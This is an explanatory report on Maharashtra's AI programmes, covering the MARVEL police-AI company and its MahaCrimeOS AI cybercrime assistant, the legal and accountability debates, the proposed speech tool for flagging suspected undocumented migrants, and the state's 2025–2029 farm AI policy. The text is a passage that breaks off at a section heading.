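# Maharashtra's AI programmes: MARVEL policing, farm policy and the state AI plan

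## MARVEL: who owns it, what its tools do and what the pilot showed

Maharashtra is a state on India's western coast with more than 110 million people. Mumbai, its capital, is the country's financial centre, and Pune and Nagpur are its next largest cities. India's constitution gives states the power to make laws on police and agriculture. The central government still writes the criminal codes, runs national databases and pays for many schemes in these fields. But the state employs the police officers and farm advisers, so it can decide by itself to give them AI tools.

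Maharashtra has started three AI programmes since 2024. In March 2024 it created MARVEL, a company that builds AI tools for the police. In June 2025 it adopted the MahaAgri-AI Policy, a plan for AI in farming that runs to 2029. In April 2026 it approved a general AI policy for the state. Devendra Fadnavis headed the home department, which oversees the police, when the state created MARVEL, and has been chief minister since December 2024.

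Indian public accounts use the units lakh (100,000) and crore (10 million). At late-2025 exchange rates, Rs 1 crore was about US$110,000.

### Ownership, money and the officer in charge

The state cabinet approved the police plan on 16 March 2024. It was one of 17 decisions the cabinet made a few hours before the Election Commission announced the dates of the national election, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Shinde Holds 3rd Cabinet Meeting in Week*. Six days later the state signed an agreement with the Indian Institute of Management (IIM) Nagpur, a public business school, and Pinaka Technologies, a private company from Chennai. DT Next's *Maharashtra to receive AI support through 'MARVEL' to expeditiously solve crimes* describes how the three divide the work. The state provides all of MARVEL's share capital. IIM Nagpur gives MARVEL an office on its campus and works with it on research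 and training. Pinaka supplies AI tools for the police, and a Home Department officer listed its earlier clients as the Indian Navy, the intelligence department of Andhra Pradesh, the income tax authority and the securities regulator.

MARVEL is a special purpose vehicle (SPV), a company set up for one defined task. It was registered on 22 April 2024, and its legal name is Maharashtra Research and Vigilance for Enhanced Law Enforcement Ltd. Both details come from the Government of Maharashtra's *AI Powered Investigation platform सॉफ्टवेअर व इतर अनुषंगिक बाबींकरिता प्रशासकीय मान्यता देणेबाबत* (2026), a Home Department resolution of 13 March 2026. Other accounts of the same company put "Advanced" before "Research", which fits the acronym better, while *A race against time* (Lim, 2025), a feature on Microsoft's news site, ends the name with "Enforcement of Reformed Laws".

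The board consists of the director of IIM Nagpur, a director of Pinaka, and the superintendent of police for Nagpur Rural, who commands the force in the district around the city. Whoever holds the superintendent's post is also the company's chief executive. Maharashtra Police's *Quarterly list of Officers of the Indian Police Service* (2026) shows that Harssh Poddar has held the post since 31 August 2023 and still held it on 6 August 2026. The officer who heads the company that supplies the tools also commands the force that tried them out, which matters when judging the results.

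Sources disagree about how much money the state is giving MARVEL. The Government of Maharashtra puts its contribution at Rs 4.2 crore a year for the first five years, or Rs 21 crore in total. Free Press Journal's *Maharashtra* reports that the cabinet allocated Rs 23.33 crore for AI in investigations, a figure usually rounded to Rs 23 crore. Legal Service India's *Maharashtra Introduces MARVEL* treats the Rs 23 crore as seed money on top of the annual sums, which would bring the five-year total to about Rs 44 crore. This is probably a mistake, because Rs 21 crore and Rs 23.33 crore are close enough to suggest that the larger figure was the budget for the whole plan and that the state pays most of it in annual instalments. It is unclear what the other Rs 2.33 crore was for. Either way, the company is small, with a yearly grant of a little under half a million US dollars.

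In April 2025 the cabinet widened MARVEL's remit to government and semi-government offices generally, as ThePrint's *Maharashtra govt to set up panel on using AI in government offices* (2025) reported. The state then moved the company under an "Empowered Committee" chaired by the chief secretary, the state's most senior civil servant. The committee also controls the budget for any large deployment.

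MARVEL builds software for the departments that request it and does not investigate cases itself. *AI joins the Force For smarter probe, Maha Police deploy ‘Crime-OS’* (Fartode, 2025) lists the tools it had ready by May 2025. One finds and matches faces in video, including live footage. Another recognises more than 600 kinds of object and alerts the police when someone on camera carries a weapon. Other tools read number plates and documents, and a chatbot sorts call records, internet logs and mobile tower dumps (lists of the phones that connected to a given mast). MARVEL's mandate also includes predictive policing, the use of past data to estimate where crime will occur. Most of the published results, however, are for MahaCrimeOS AI, a separate assistant for officers who investigate cybercrime.

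### One complaint, from intake to the bank letters

Lim followed one case through the system. Nitu Y, a bank clerk in Nagpur district, paid more than 3 million rupees into a fake share-trading app in March and April 2025. The app showed profits of 9 million rupees, but when she tried to withdraw them, the operators demanded a commission. She paid it and grew suspicious when they denied receiving it. She then called 1930, the national cybercrime helpline, and her complaint went to the police station in Saoner.

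There the officer uploads whatever the victim has. Nitu brought a web address, a social media account, phone numbers, screenshots of messages and bank statements. According to Microsoft's *Safeguarding Society with Visionary AI Leadership*, the software accepts PDFs, audio recordings, images and handwritten notes, and works in English, Hindi and Marathi, the state's main language. It extracts the facts an investigator needs and files each in its section of the case record. It took 15 minutes to lodge the first information report (FIR), the document Indian police use to register a serious offence and open an investigation.

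Once the case record exists, a chat assistant analyses it and proposes an investigation plan based on the Maharashtra police's protocols and the text of India's criminal laws. For the laws, it uses retrieval-augmented generation, in which the program searches a library of documents and gives the relevant passages to the language model along with the question. Poddar says the plan combines the standard procedure with knowledge about that type of fraud and adapts both to the facts of the complaint.

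Most of the time saving seems to come at the next stage, when the police write to banks and other companies. Nitu's money had passed through 40 to 50 banks, and the police have to write to each of them. The software drafts these letters, which ask for account details or a freeze. It also drafts requests to telecom companies for call records or to block a number, and to social media companies to take down an account. A police official told Fartode that when a bank replies, the software reads the transactions, marks the suspicious ones and gives the officer a summary. It can also look up a phone number in open sources and, according to Microsoft, profile "persons of interest".

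The officer then decides which suggestion to follow and which letter to send. Microsoft calls human oversight central to the design, but public descriptions give little detail on how it works in practice, such as whether an officer must confirm each account number before sending a freeze request. Ashish Singh Thakur, the assistant police inspector on Nitu's case, said he no longer has to worry about missing information or making mistakes in his letters. That is probably a relief for an overloaded officer, but it is also slightly worrying, because a language model can misread a handwritten digit, and one wrong digit in a freeze request can lock a stranger's account.

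Thakur estimates that gathering the information for a case like this used to take two to three months. This time he needed about a week, including the wait for replies. About six months after the fraud, the police had recovered roughly 800,000 rupees from frozen accounts, about a quarter of the loss, but Lim mentions no arrest.

Three organisations built MahaCrimeOS AI. CyberEye, a security company from Hyderabad, wrote the underlying engine, CrimeOS. MARVEL adapted it by supplying the state's investigation protocols and having the software configured in Marathi. Microsoft provides the cloud it runs on and access to OpenAI's language models, and engineers at its India Development Center helped standardise the workflows, according to the company's press release *Maharashtra leads India’s AI-powered cybercrime fight* (2025). Some press reports overstate MARVEL's part by crediting it with developing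 the product itself. None of these accounts mentions Pinaka, the technology partner in the founding agreement.

### The Nagpur pilot

Police in Nagpur district have used the tool since April 2025. Microsoft gives the number of stations as 23 in its press release and 25 on its customer page. It says the higher figure includes the Cyber Crime Police Station, which explains at most one of the two extra stations. This difference is trivial, but the figures for results are a bigger problem.

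*Maharashtra to Roll Out MahaCrimeOS AI Across 1,100 Police Stations*, from the news aggregator Particle News, gives three figures: 127 officers trained, 261 cases, and a cut of up to 80% in investigation time. It attributes the 80% to unnamed officials. Vision IAS's *Satya Nadella launches AI powered tool for Maharashtra Police* (2025), a digest for civil-service candidates based on an Indian Express explainer, also gives the 261 cases and adds that they include significant financial frauds in Nagpur. No original report with a method has been found, so it is unclear who timed the investigations, how many they timed, or what they compared them with.

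The total of 127 trained officers by December is plausible. In May 2025 the police had trained two people per station, which would be about 46, and 127 works out to five or six per station.

The 261 cases seem few compared with the caseload described in Microsoft's own feature. Sangita Gawande, a cybercrime investigator with the Nagpur Rural police, told Lim that she had seen about 200 cases a month for the past two years. At that rate, one investigator would see 261 cases in less than six weeks. Thakur said he now handles seven or eight cases a month, up from one. At that rate from April to December, he alone would account for between a fifth and a quarter of the total. Gawande may have been counting complaints while the officials counted registered FIRs. Even so, officers had used the tool for only part of the district's cybercrime work, and nothing is known about how they chose those cases.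 If they used it mainly for bank frauds that required dozens of letters, the saving would be far larger than on an ordinary case.

The 80% figure is a maximum ("up to"), so the average could be much lower. It is also suspiciously close to the reduction in Thakur's account, from two or three months to one week, or about 90%. That reduction applies only to gathering information, which is one stage of an investigation. Filing charges, forensic work and the trial come afterwards, and drafting letters faster does little to speed them up.

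The tool plausibly saves clerical time, since language models are good at writing 50 nearly identical letters and the officers' accounts agree with one another. The figures don't cover convictions, and few cybercrime cases from 2025 would have reached a verdict by that December. They also don't include an error rate, such as the share of extracted account numbers that were wrong or of freezes that hit the wrong person. There was no comparison group of stations without the tool. Everyone who has publicly vouched for the results works for the force that uses the tool, the company that adapted it or the firms that sell it.

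### Work outside the police

The state also credits MARVEL with results in other fields, in *‘MARVEL’ Brings AI-Powered Crime Prediction to Maharashtra’s Law Enforcement* (2025), published by NITI Aayog, the central government's policy think tank. According to a disclaimer on the page, NITI Aayog publishes such submissions "as is", without endorsing or validating them, so the results are best read as the state's own claims.

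The most striking claim is that MARVEL's software identified 5,600 cases of severe and moderate acute malnutrition in Sindhudurg, a coastal district in the south of the state. If health workers then found and treated those people, this would be a more valuable result than anything in the police pilot. But the claim comes without figures for how many people were screened, how many cases a clinician confirmed, or how many routine checks would have caught anyway. Without those figures, we can't rule out that the count is large because the software flagged too many healthy children.

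The second claim is that during the state assembly elections MARVEL's software generated about 1,500 alerts for police, excise and transport officials enforcing the code of conduct that binds parties and governments during a campaign. The state has not said how many led to a seizure or a complaint. According to the same page, 16 state departments use MARVEL's tools. It also describes a system that uses sound to detect wild animals and warn people who live near forests.

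### How far the rollout has gone

Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, presented MahaCrimeOS AI in Mumbai on 12 December 2025. Microsoft's two accounts of the day differ on whether statewide expansion was a firm plan or a proposal. According to the feature by Lim, the state and Microsoft announced that the tool "will be extended" to all 1,100 police stations in Maharashtra. According to the press release, Fadnavis "proposed its future expansion". Much of the press reported the expansion as firm, including Outlook Business in *Maharashtra Rolls Out Microsoft-Powered MahaCrimeOS AI to All 1,100 Police Stations*.

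The state's own paperwork supports the weaker one. On 10 December, two days before the event, the Empowered Committee met in Nagpur and approved an "AI Powered Investigation platform" for Nagpur Rural alone, as a pilot, at a cost of Rs 2 crore. MARVEL receives Rs 1.5 crore of this "on nomination basis", which means without competing bids. The Home Department keeps Rs 50 lakh to compile court cases and other material for the platform. The committee attached conditions:

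- It must see the outcomes of the pilot before any statewide expansion.
- An expansion must go through proper procurement, with no preference for one vendor.
- The price of hosting must come from a tender.
- The state must receive the intellectual property in the platform, so that it can use it elsewhere.
- The platform must connect to CCTNS, the national network of police records.

The state's IT department, which gave technical clearance, suggested exploring whether the software could run in Maharashtra's own data centre. It also noted that the cost estimate came from MARVEL, the company that would receive most of the money.

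The Government of Maharashtra formalised this in an order on 13 March 2026. The order refers to a platform still under development and does not name MahaCrimeOS AI, but it most likely covers that tool or its next version, since the district, company and purpose are the same. If so, officers had been using the tool for almost a year before the pilot's funding came through, and the December 2025 figures predate the pilot that the committee is supposed to judge.

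As of early December 2026, there is no public sign that the committee has approved expanding the tool from the one district where it is live to the planned 1,100 stations. The plan has no published price. If each station cost about Rs 6.5 lakh, the amount MARVEL receives for the pilot, the total would be roughly Rs 72 crore. The actual cost could be well below that because part of the pilot money pays for software that the state will then own, though hosting would be extra.

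Other police units have developed their own tools. In Beed, a district in the centre of the state, the police built a platform called DeepEye AI. It passed a state-level evaluation in July 2026, according to *DeepEye AI* (Gajbhiye, 2026), a report based on a police press release. Three outside experts, from an AI company, a government computing centre and a science institute, went through 65 test cases in a day. The Beed police trained the system on every FIR in the district since 2017 and on more than 800 charge sheets. They say it drafts an FIR in three to four minutes, compared with three to four hours by hand. The panel was satisfied, but the report contains no scores, and a day of demonstrations shows more about whether the software works at all than about how often it makes mistakes.

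DeepEye AI duplicates much of what MahaCrimeOS AI does. Both take in complaints as speech or scanned documents, point to the relevant law, suggest lines of investigation and analyse call records. DeepEye AI also covers later stages of a case. It drafts charge sheets, looks for contradictions between witness statements and tracks the trial.

On 21 November 2026 Fadnavis announced that a third system, "Tapas Sarathi", was in development (*tapas* is Marathi for investigation, and a *sarathi* is a charioteer or guide). It is meant to cover every stage from the FIR to the charge sheet, as well as evidence management, according to Prokerala's *Maha CM Fadnavis inaugurates high-tech facilities for Brihanmumbai Police Commissionerate* (2026). He made the announcement at an event for the Mumbai police, and Pudhari News' *Mumbai Police AI Investigation System* (2026) describes Tapas Sarathi as a system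 for that force.

No official appears to have explained whether one of the three systems will replace another, whether they will share data, or whether Tapas Sarathi builds on either of the older two. The reports on DeepEye AI and Tapas Sarathi do not mention MahaCrimeOS AI. Fadnavis's announcement suggests that the government had not settled on MahaCrimeOS AI for every station a year after proposing it. The government is free to choose a different system, because the committee's conditions require a statewide contract to be open to other vendors.

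## The case for and against AI policing in Maharashtra

### The state's case

Indians reported nearly 2.27 million cybercrimes in 2024 and lost more than 228 billion rupees (about US$2.5 billion), according to central government data that Lim cites. The state's case for police AI starts with the shortage of officers who can handle these complaints. Sangita Gawande, the Nagpur Rural investigator, gets about 200 cases a month, up from two or three when she started seven years earlier. Harssh Poddar, MARVEL's chief executive, told Lim that some investigators "almost froze" when they got a cyber case and waited for a senior colleague's instructions, a delay that leaves more time for the victim's money to be moved.

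Poddar's other main argument is that a single state-owned company should build the tools, as in Maharashtra. In Indian Masterminds' *India's First AI Policing Model?*, he says that other states let each department buy its own software, so their systems can't exchange data, and that using private designers puts sensitive government records at risk.

Poddar also describes a case in which the tools helped police find a truck that had killed a woman in Nagpur Rural. The only clue was the truck's red markings. The police ran two algorithms on video from toll booths, one to find trucks with similar markings and one to find anomalies in speed and distance. That left three trucks, and the police seized the one they wanted in the northern state of Uttar Pradesh. This seems like a good use of AI, because the software spared officers the tedious work of watching the video, and they could then inspect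 the three trucks themselves.

The state's leaders also say that officers will keep making the decisions. "AI will not replace human judgment," Sujata Saunik, then the chief secretary, said in the state's submission to NITI Aayog, though she expected it to improve conviction rates. She told The Better India that officials would have to interpret the predictive models' output. Fadnavis calls ethical and responsible AI the government's "core motto". In May 2026 he said that charge sheets used to take months but that officers could now do much of the work during the investigation (News On AIR, 2026).

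### The critics' case

SFLC.in, an Indian digital-rights group, accepts that police forces are overworked and short of staff. But in *Tracing The Rise of Predictive Policing in India*, it objects that police are adopting AI faster than India is developing legal safeguards, and that the data behind predictions is skewed. Police record more offences in places they patrol heavily, so a model trained on those records rates these places as risky. Commanders then send more patrols, which record more offences, and the next version of the model learns from those, so the risk score can keep rising even if crime doesn't. Crimes against women, caste violence and offences by powerful people often go unrecorded, so the model has little data on them.

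Two lawyers, Bhandari and Jain, make a similar argument in *Use of AI and technology in law enforcement*. They add that nobody appears to have audited whether CCTV cameras reduce crime in any Indian state.

These critics are writing about Indian police AI in general, and neither text names MARVEL. A second SFLC.in post, *Artificial Intelligence and Surveillance in India*, discusses Maharashtra, but its examples are tools used by district and city police. The Internet Freedom Foundation, another digital-rights group, and several legal scholars have criticised the state's speech-screening project, again without mentioning MARVEL. AI CERTs' *Maharashtra AI immigrant identification sparks policing debate* does name MARVEL and complains that the state has not published its terms for cloud hosting, data retention and vendor audits. But AI CERTs sells training certificates, and its article gives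 few sources.

The feedback loop is a serious problem for predictive policing, which is in MARVEL's mandate. It is a much weaker objection to MahaCrimeOS AI. Victims start cybercrime cases by calling a helpline, so extra patrols in a poor neighbourhood don't lead to more complaints about crimes such as fake share-trading apps.

### Does police AI have a legal basis?

In *Puttaswamy v. Union of India* (2017), the Supreme Court recognised privacy as a fundamental right and set out the proportionality test, under which a state intrusion must have a basis in law, serve a legitimate aim and go no further than that aim requires. Some accounts list safeguards against abuse as a separate requirement. The Bombay High Court, which has jurisdiction over Maharashtra, applied the test in 2019. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2020), it held that the state must show that its action passes the test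 and that invoking law and order is not enough.

MARVEL operates under a cabinet decision and Home Department orders. When the central home ministry cited a 2009 cabinet note as the legal basis for its facial recognition system, the Carnegie Endowment replied that a cabinet note is a procedural document, not law. By the same reasoning, Maharashtra's cabinet could create and fund a company but could not give the police new powers over people's data.

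The police don't need new powers for much of what MahaCrimeOS AI does. India's code of criminal procedure already lets investigators demand records and seize property, and it makes little legal difference whether a person or a program drafts a request to a bank. Face matching on live video is harder to fit within these powers. SFLC.in argues that general police powers were never meant to cover continuous, automated or biometric surveillance. This seems right, although no court appears to have decided the point for MARVEL's tools. A challenge to a face-matching app used by police in neighbouring Telangana is before that state's High Court.

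**Legitimate aim.** Investigating fraud clearly qualifies, and SFLC.in accepts that preventing accidents in a festival crowd may too.

Live face matching processes everyone who walks past a camera, while the fraud assistant mostly handles documents supplied by a victim and records of accounts linked to the case. During the 2025 Ganesh festival, police cameras in Pune generated more than 800,000 alerts, and police flagged about 250 people for criminal records or suspicious activity, according to SFLC.in. Many of the alerts may have been about crowding, so these figures don't give a false-alarm rate. To pass the test, the state would still have to explain why counting people without identifying them was not enough.

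India's phone-tapping rules offer a model for safeguards on AI policing. In 1997 the Supreme Court required approval from the home secretary, a review within a fixed time and the destruction of irrelevant material, according to *Big Brother 2.0*, by two law researchers in Bar & Bench. Maharashtra has published no comparable rules for MARVEL's tools.

The Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023 does little to fill the gap. The central government brought the first parts into force in November 2025, and under the timetable it published then, the main duties start only in May 2027. The exemptions start at the same time, and they are broad:

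- Section 7(c) lets the state process personal data without consent to carry out its legal functions.
- Section 17(1)(c) removes most duties, though not the duty to keep data secure, when the purpose is to prevent, detect, investigate or prosecute an offence.
- Section 17(2)(a) lets the central government exempt named state bodies entirely, on grounds such as security and public order.

SFLC.in also points out that the Act gives people no right to object to an automated decision or to have a human review it. Poddar himself says that India has no specific law on AI and that the data law exempts government uses. Still, Parliament can't exempt the police from the constitution, so they will have to pass the proportionality test even after May 2027.

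On 30 June 2026 the state promised to set up an expert panel within 30 days to write operating procedures for AI. Mhamunkar's *Maharashtra To Form Expert Panel For AI SOPs Within 30 Days* reports that Yogesh Kadam, the junior home minister, told the state assembly that the panel would report within four to six months and that its recommendations would go to the central government. If the state kept to the schedule, the report is due by late January 2027. Such procedures could provide safeguards, but they would not be a statute. In the same debate, opposition members complained that the legislature's building had a facial recognition system and that nobody had asked for their consent.

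### Does public ownership mean public control?

Poddar's worry about private vendors applies to MahaCrimeOS AI, his own flagship product, because private companies supply its engine, cloud and language models. Another private supplier, Pinaka, has a seat on MARVEL's board.

Owning MARVEL gives the state some leverage over suppliers. MARVEL can write data-protection terms into its contracts and, in principle, change suppliers. The conditions that the state's Empowered Committee attached to the Nagpur pilot, including a transfer of intellectual property, would increase that leverage. But until the state publishes the contracts, outsiders can't tell who may see case files, how long a supplier keeps them or whether the state can inspect the supplier's systems.

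Poddar also says that academics at IIM Nagpur assess the tools for ethical problems while MARVEL is designing them. This is better than no review, but it is not independent, because the institute's director sits on MARVEL's board. IIM Nagpur does not appear to have published any of these assessments.

The Right to Information (RTI) Act lets citizens request records from any body that a government owns, controls or substantially finances. MARVEL fits this definition, so the Act almost certainly applies to it, although no published ruling confirms this. States can exempt their security and intelligence organisations, but there is no public sign that Maharashtra has exempted MARVEL.

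Getting information about MARVEL may be harder. When Bhandari and Jain's team asked the Delhi and Kolkata police for details of their facial recognition systems, the forces refused, citing commercial confidence and a complete exemption. The Delhi police answered in July 2022, after the Central Information Commission, which hears RTI appeals, ordered them to. MARVEL could make the same commercial argument on behalf of its suppliers. Section 44(3) of the data protection law, in force since November 2025, has also made it easier for officials to withhold personal information. Iram and Hannan warn in *Citizenship at the Altar of Algorithms* (2026) that officials could use this section to shield AI profiling from scrutiny.

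As a government-owned company, MARVEL is also subject to audit under the Companies Act. The Comptroller and Auditor General, India's national auditor, appoints its auditors and can examine its accounts, and the state must put its annual report before the legislature. A financial audit shows whether MARVEL spent its money properly, but not how often its software matches the wrong face. Measuring that would take a performance audit with technical tests, and no such audit of MARVEL appears to have been published.

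### What can an officer check?

Whether an officer can easily check an AI's output depends on the tool. An officer using MahaCrimeOS AI can compare an account number with the victim's bank statement, or look up the section of law the software cites. Both checks take a minute or two, though an officer with 50 letters to send may skip them. "Automation bias", the tendency to trust a machine's output without checking it, is a particular risk when the output is usually right.

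A face match or a crime forecast is much harder to check, because the officer sees a score or a highlighted area on a map but not the reasons behind it. The Delhi police told Bhandari and Jain that they treat a similarity of 80% or more as a positive match, and that they may still pursue weaker matches if they find other evidence. A similarity score is not the probability that a match is correct, so Bhandari and Jain are wrong to take this threshold to mean a 20% margin of error. The error rate depends on the software, the quality of the image and the number of faces in the database. To know it, officers would need test results from the conditions in which they use the tool.

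India has no special statute for AI-assisted evidence, and its courts apply the general rules, according to the Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice. In a trademark case brought by the shoe company Christian Louboutin, the Delhi High Court held that courts can't decide questions of fact or law on the basis of answers from chatbots such as ChatGPT. So a prosecutor would probably have to prove a suspicious transfer with the bank's records, not the software's summary of them. In a judgment that Iram and Hannan quote, the Bombay High Court warned against sacrificing natural justice "at the altar of AI expediency".

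As part of the state's response to concerns about evidence, police will verify digital files with hash values, Prokerala reported in November 2026. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file. Checking hashes can reveal tampering, but it can't detect an AI system's mistakes, such as a false match from an unaltered video.

Courts also review evidence late. If the software misreads an account number and the wrong account is frozen, a judge may eventually throw out the evidence, but by then the account holder could have been without money for months. For mistakes like this, a quick way to appeal a freeze would help more than strict rules at trial.

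### From fraud to prediction

Critics also fear that police will get a tool for one purpose and use it for others. Delhi is their main example. In 2018 the Delhi High Court let the police use facial recognition to trace missing children, and the police later used it to screen crowds at political rallies and protests, according to SFLC.in.

MARVEL's remit has grown from policing to government offices in general. Some of this is harmless, since a tool that warns villagers about wild animals poses little threat to privacy. The shift from investigating reported crimes to predicting who might commit them is more worrying, and district forces have already made it. In Akola, Project Trinetra gives repeat offenders risk scores based on their convictions and location, and the police patrol more where high-scoring people live. In Washim, Smart Prahari looks for patterns in FIRs and suggests patrol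 routes. SFLC.in found no formal approval, legal framework or independent evaluation for Smart Prahari.

Trinetra's supporters reply that it concentrates on people with a criminal history instead of watching everyone. That is a fair point, and convictions are better data than arrests or complaints. But patrols can still cause a feedback loop, because an offender who lives in a heavily patrolled area is more likely to be caught again than one who doesn't. The police could test for this by comparing Trinetra's forecasts with crimes that victims report, since those reports depend less on where officers are.

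### The speech-screening tool

The most disputed project is a tool that would use people's speech to flag suspected undocumented Bangladeshis and Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority who have fled persecution in Myanmar. The state is developing it with the Indian Institute of Technology Bombay, a leading public engineering university, at a cost of Rs 3 crore (about US$330,000).

Officials attribute the planned AI language tool to the state's IT department, according to Gupta (2026) in *Maharashtra, IIT Bombay Plans AI-Based Language Tool To Flag Suspected Bangladeshi Nationals*. AI CERTs credits MARVEL but gives no source, and no official or first-hand source describes the tool as a MARVEL product. Responsibility is unclear within the government too. Ashish Shelar, the IT minister, told Scroll that the chief minister's office was handling the project and that he did not know the finer details.

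Fadnavis announced the tool on 11 January 2026, at the launch of his alliance's manifesto for the Mumbai city election. "With AI, we'll identify and deport 100% Bangladeshis," he said. He put its accuracy at 60% and expected it to reach 100% in four months (Singh, 2026, *Maha to get AI tool to detect illegal B'deshi immigrants*). Later that month he told journalists that it had a success rate of "up to 60%" and would be ready in six months, The Observer Post reported in *Maharashtra developing AI tool with IIT Bombay to identify 'illegal Bangladeshis'*.

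Fadnavis did not explain what the 60% measured. If the developers tested the tool on equal numbers of Indian and Bangladeshi speakers, random guessing would have scored 50%. Maitra (2026), in *India Is Using AI to Police Identity and Expel Minorities*, misreads Fadnavis's statement as giving a 60% error rate.

Experts on the region doubt that more development will fix the problem. An accent can show roughly where someone learned to speak, but not their citizenship. Bengali is spoken on both sides of the border, and millions of people crossed it after the partition of India in 1947 and the war that created Bangladesh in 1971. Adil Hossain, a political anthropologist, told Scroll that people in Nadia, a district in the Indian state of West Bengal, speak like people in Chuadanga, the Bangladeshi district across the border. In Assam's Barak Valley, many Indians speak Sylheti, the dialect of Sylhet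 in Bangladesh.

Maitra compares the project with software that Germany's migration office has used since 2017 to check the dialects of asylum seekers. Several other European countries and Turkey tested the technology and decided it was not mature enough. He also warns that Bengali Muslims in India may sound more like Bangladeshis than Bengali Hindus do, in which case the tool would partly be detecting religion.

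Officials reply that the tool is only a first screen. Police would check the documents of anyone it flags, and officials say its output will not be final proof of nationality, according to The Tatva. But the first screen matters a lot when few of the people screened are the ones police are looking for.

Suppose the police screen 1,000 people, 50 of whom are undocumented, and the tool is right 60% of the time for both groups. It correctly flags 30 of the 50 and misses 20. It also wrongly flags 40% of the other 950, which is 380 people. Of the 410 people flagged, about 7% are undocumented. If the police had picked 410 people at random, about 5% would have been undocumented, so the screening achieves very little. Even if the tool were right 95% of the time, half of the people it flagged would be wrongly flagged.

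The document check is supposed to clear these people, so the state's reply depends on how well that check works. In June 2025 Maharashtra police picked up four men from West Bengal who were living in Mira Bhayander, near Mumbai, and forced them into Bangladesh. The authorities later brought them back. According to Scroll, police in several states have expelled Indian citizens without giving them the time or opportunity to prove their citizenship. Migrant labourers are among the people least likely to have their papers at hand.

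Two lawyers at the Internet Freedom Foundation argue in The Quint's *Can an Algorithm Decide Who Belongs?* that choosing whom to investigate is itself a serious decision, and that the state has described no way to challenge a wrong flag. Collecting the voices is also a problem. Maitra notes that the Immigration and Foreigners Act of 2025 allows the authorities to take voice data from foreigners. But the police would be recording people because they don't yet know who is a foreigner, and most of those recorded could be Indian citizens.

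A defender could reply that officers already judge people by their accents, and that a tested tool might do so more accurately. This is possible, but showing it would require a published comparison of the tool and officers on speakers from both sides of the border. The developers have not even disclosed their training data, and IIT Bombay declined to answer Scroll's questions.

Both of Fadnavis's deadlines passed by the end of July 2026. As of early December, there is no public sign that the state has launched the tool, published a test of it or cancelled it. Expulsions have continued. The state expelled 3,541 people as Bangladeshis in two and a half years, according to Prahaar's June report, *Bangladeshi infiltrators* (2026).

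## AI for farmers: the 2025–2029 policy, the advisory app and the doubts

Maharashtra's AI programme for agriculture is less dangerous than its police tools because a farmer can ignore bad advice from an app, but the programme could affect many more people. Nearly half of the state's population depends on farming, according to the World Bank's *Maharashtra Project on Climate Resilient Agriculture Phase* (2025), an appraisal of a loan to the state. The state's 15.28 million farm holdings average 1.34 hectares, and about 82% of its crop area depends on rain. In 2023 two-thirds of the state had a drought, and some drought-prone areas also flooded. The bank links this erratic weather to high suicide rates among farmers.

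The state has about 13,000 field staff to advise these farmers, or one for roughly every 1,200 holdings. An officer who went to five farms every working day would need most of a year to visit each holding once. The best argument for an advisory app is that a farmer who finds an unfamiliar insect on the cotton needs an answer within days.

The state also argues that records of land, soil, weather, pests and prices sit in separate government databases, and that no start-up could collect this information for millions of farms by itself. The MahaAgri-AI Policy therefore has the state share its data and pay for trials of other people's tools, as well as advise farmers directly.

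### The budget

The state cabinet approved the policy on 17 June 2025 and promised Rs 500 crore (about US$55 million) for its first three years, as Lokmat Times' *Cabinet clears MahaAgri-AI Policy to put Maharashtra at the forefront* (2025) reported. That is about Rs 330 per holding, spread over three years. The policy divides the money as follows:

| Purpose | Rs crore |
|---|---|
| AI and Agritech Innovation Centre | 30 |
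| Digital infrastructure (including 10 for VISTAAR, the advisory service, and 10 for the data exchange, sandbox and cloud) | 50 |
| Support for projects | 350 |
| Capacity building | 50 |
| Conference and hackathons | 20 |
| **Total** | **500** |

Project support gets 70% of the policy's money, while the advisory service and the data exchange, which get most of the publicity, receive only 4%. The state had not chosen any of the projects when it adopted the policy. Choosing them later is defensible in a field that changes so fast, and the cabinet expects to amend the policy. But the policy's value now depends mainly on how well officials pick projects and whether they stop funding the ones that fail.

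### How a start-up gets the money

The policy has three tiers of management. A steering committee sits at the top, with a technical committee below it. The AI and Agritech Innovation Centre does the daily work, including selecting and financing projects and arranging partnerships.

Start-ups apply through the centre's portal. One with only an idea, such as detecting onion disease from photographs, can seek a grant of up to Rs 40 lakh (about US$44,000) for research and a prototype, according to Startup Grants India's *AI & AgriTech Innovation Center*, a listing of public grants. The centre also offers mentors, datasets and a "sandbox", where developers can test software before releasing it. Under the policy, separate centres at four state agricultural universities are responsible for incubation, guided by India's leading technical institutes.

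Once the prototype works, the start-up can apply for up to Rs 2 crore for a field trial. The centre gives the start-up access to farmers and test sites, and expects it to measure the tool's effects and test its business model. If every trial received the full Rs 2 crore, the whole project budget would pay for 175 trials.

Public money probably starts to taper off at the field trial. Startup Grants India describes the second grant as preparation for commercial use, so a company that wants to expand would need paying customers or a government contract. Selling to farmers could be difficult, because those with 1.34 hectares have little to spend on software. More likely buyers are insurers, food processors, seed and pesticide sellers, and the state. Some of these buyers have reasons to want advice that serves their interests better than the farmer's.

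### Progress against the timetable

The policy allowed three months to set up its institutions, nine months to start pilots and twelve months to begin scaling up across the state. Counted from the cabinet's approval, the deadlines fell in mid-September 2025, mid-March 2026 and mid-June 2026.

The innovation centre now exists, although it is unclear whether it opened on time. Startup Grants India reports that the World Bank and Wadhwani AI, a non-profit institute, support it. The promised global conference took place in Mumbai on 22 February 2026. *Maharashtra Leads India's AI Revolution in Agriculture with New Policy* reports that the state signed agreements there with partners including the World Bank and Wageningen University, a Dutch centre of farm research.

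Fadnavis and other officials also launched four products at the conference. FinTech BizNews' *30 Lakh Farmers Accessed Maha-Vistaar AI App* (2026) lists them as the data exchange, a telephone advice service, a tool that identifies pests from photographs, and a language model for Bhili, a tribal language. If these count as pilots, the state met its second deadline with about three weeks to spare. But they were the state's own products, and the policy set aside most of its money for outside projects. The centre's call for proposals has closed, and there is no public list of winners.

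The third deadline is harder to judge. The advisory app was available across the state well before June 2026. But on 21 August, two months after statewide expansion was due to begin, Fadnavis ordered the agriculture department to start a new AI pilot with 10,000 farmers, according to Prokerala's *Maharashtra to implement project on AI and 'Digital Twin Learning'* (2026). That is fewer than one holding in 1,500. In early October the state minister Nitesh Rane launched another project, meant to protect mango and cashew crops from changing weather, Prahaar reported. It is unclear whether either project draws on the policy's budget.

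Nearly half of the three-year funding period has passed, but the state does not appear to have published how much of the Rs 500 crore it has spent. Without that figure, it is impossible to tell whether the project fund is operating slowly or has hardly started.

### The data exchange and the farmer's consent

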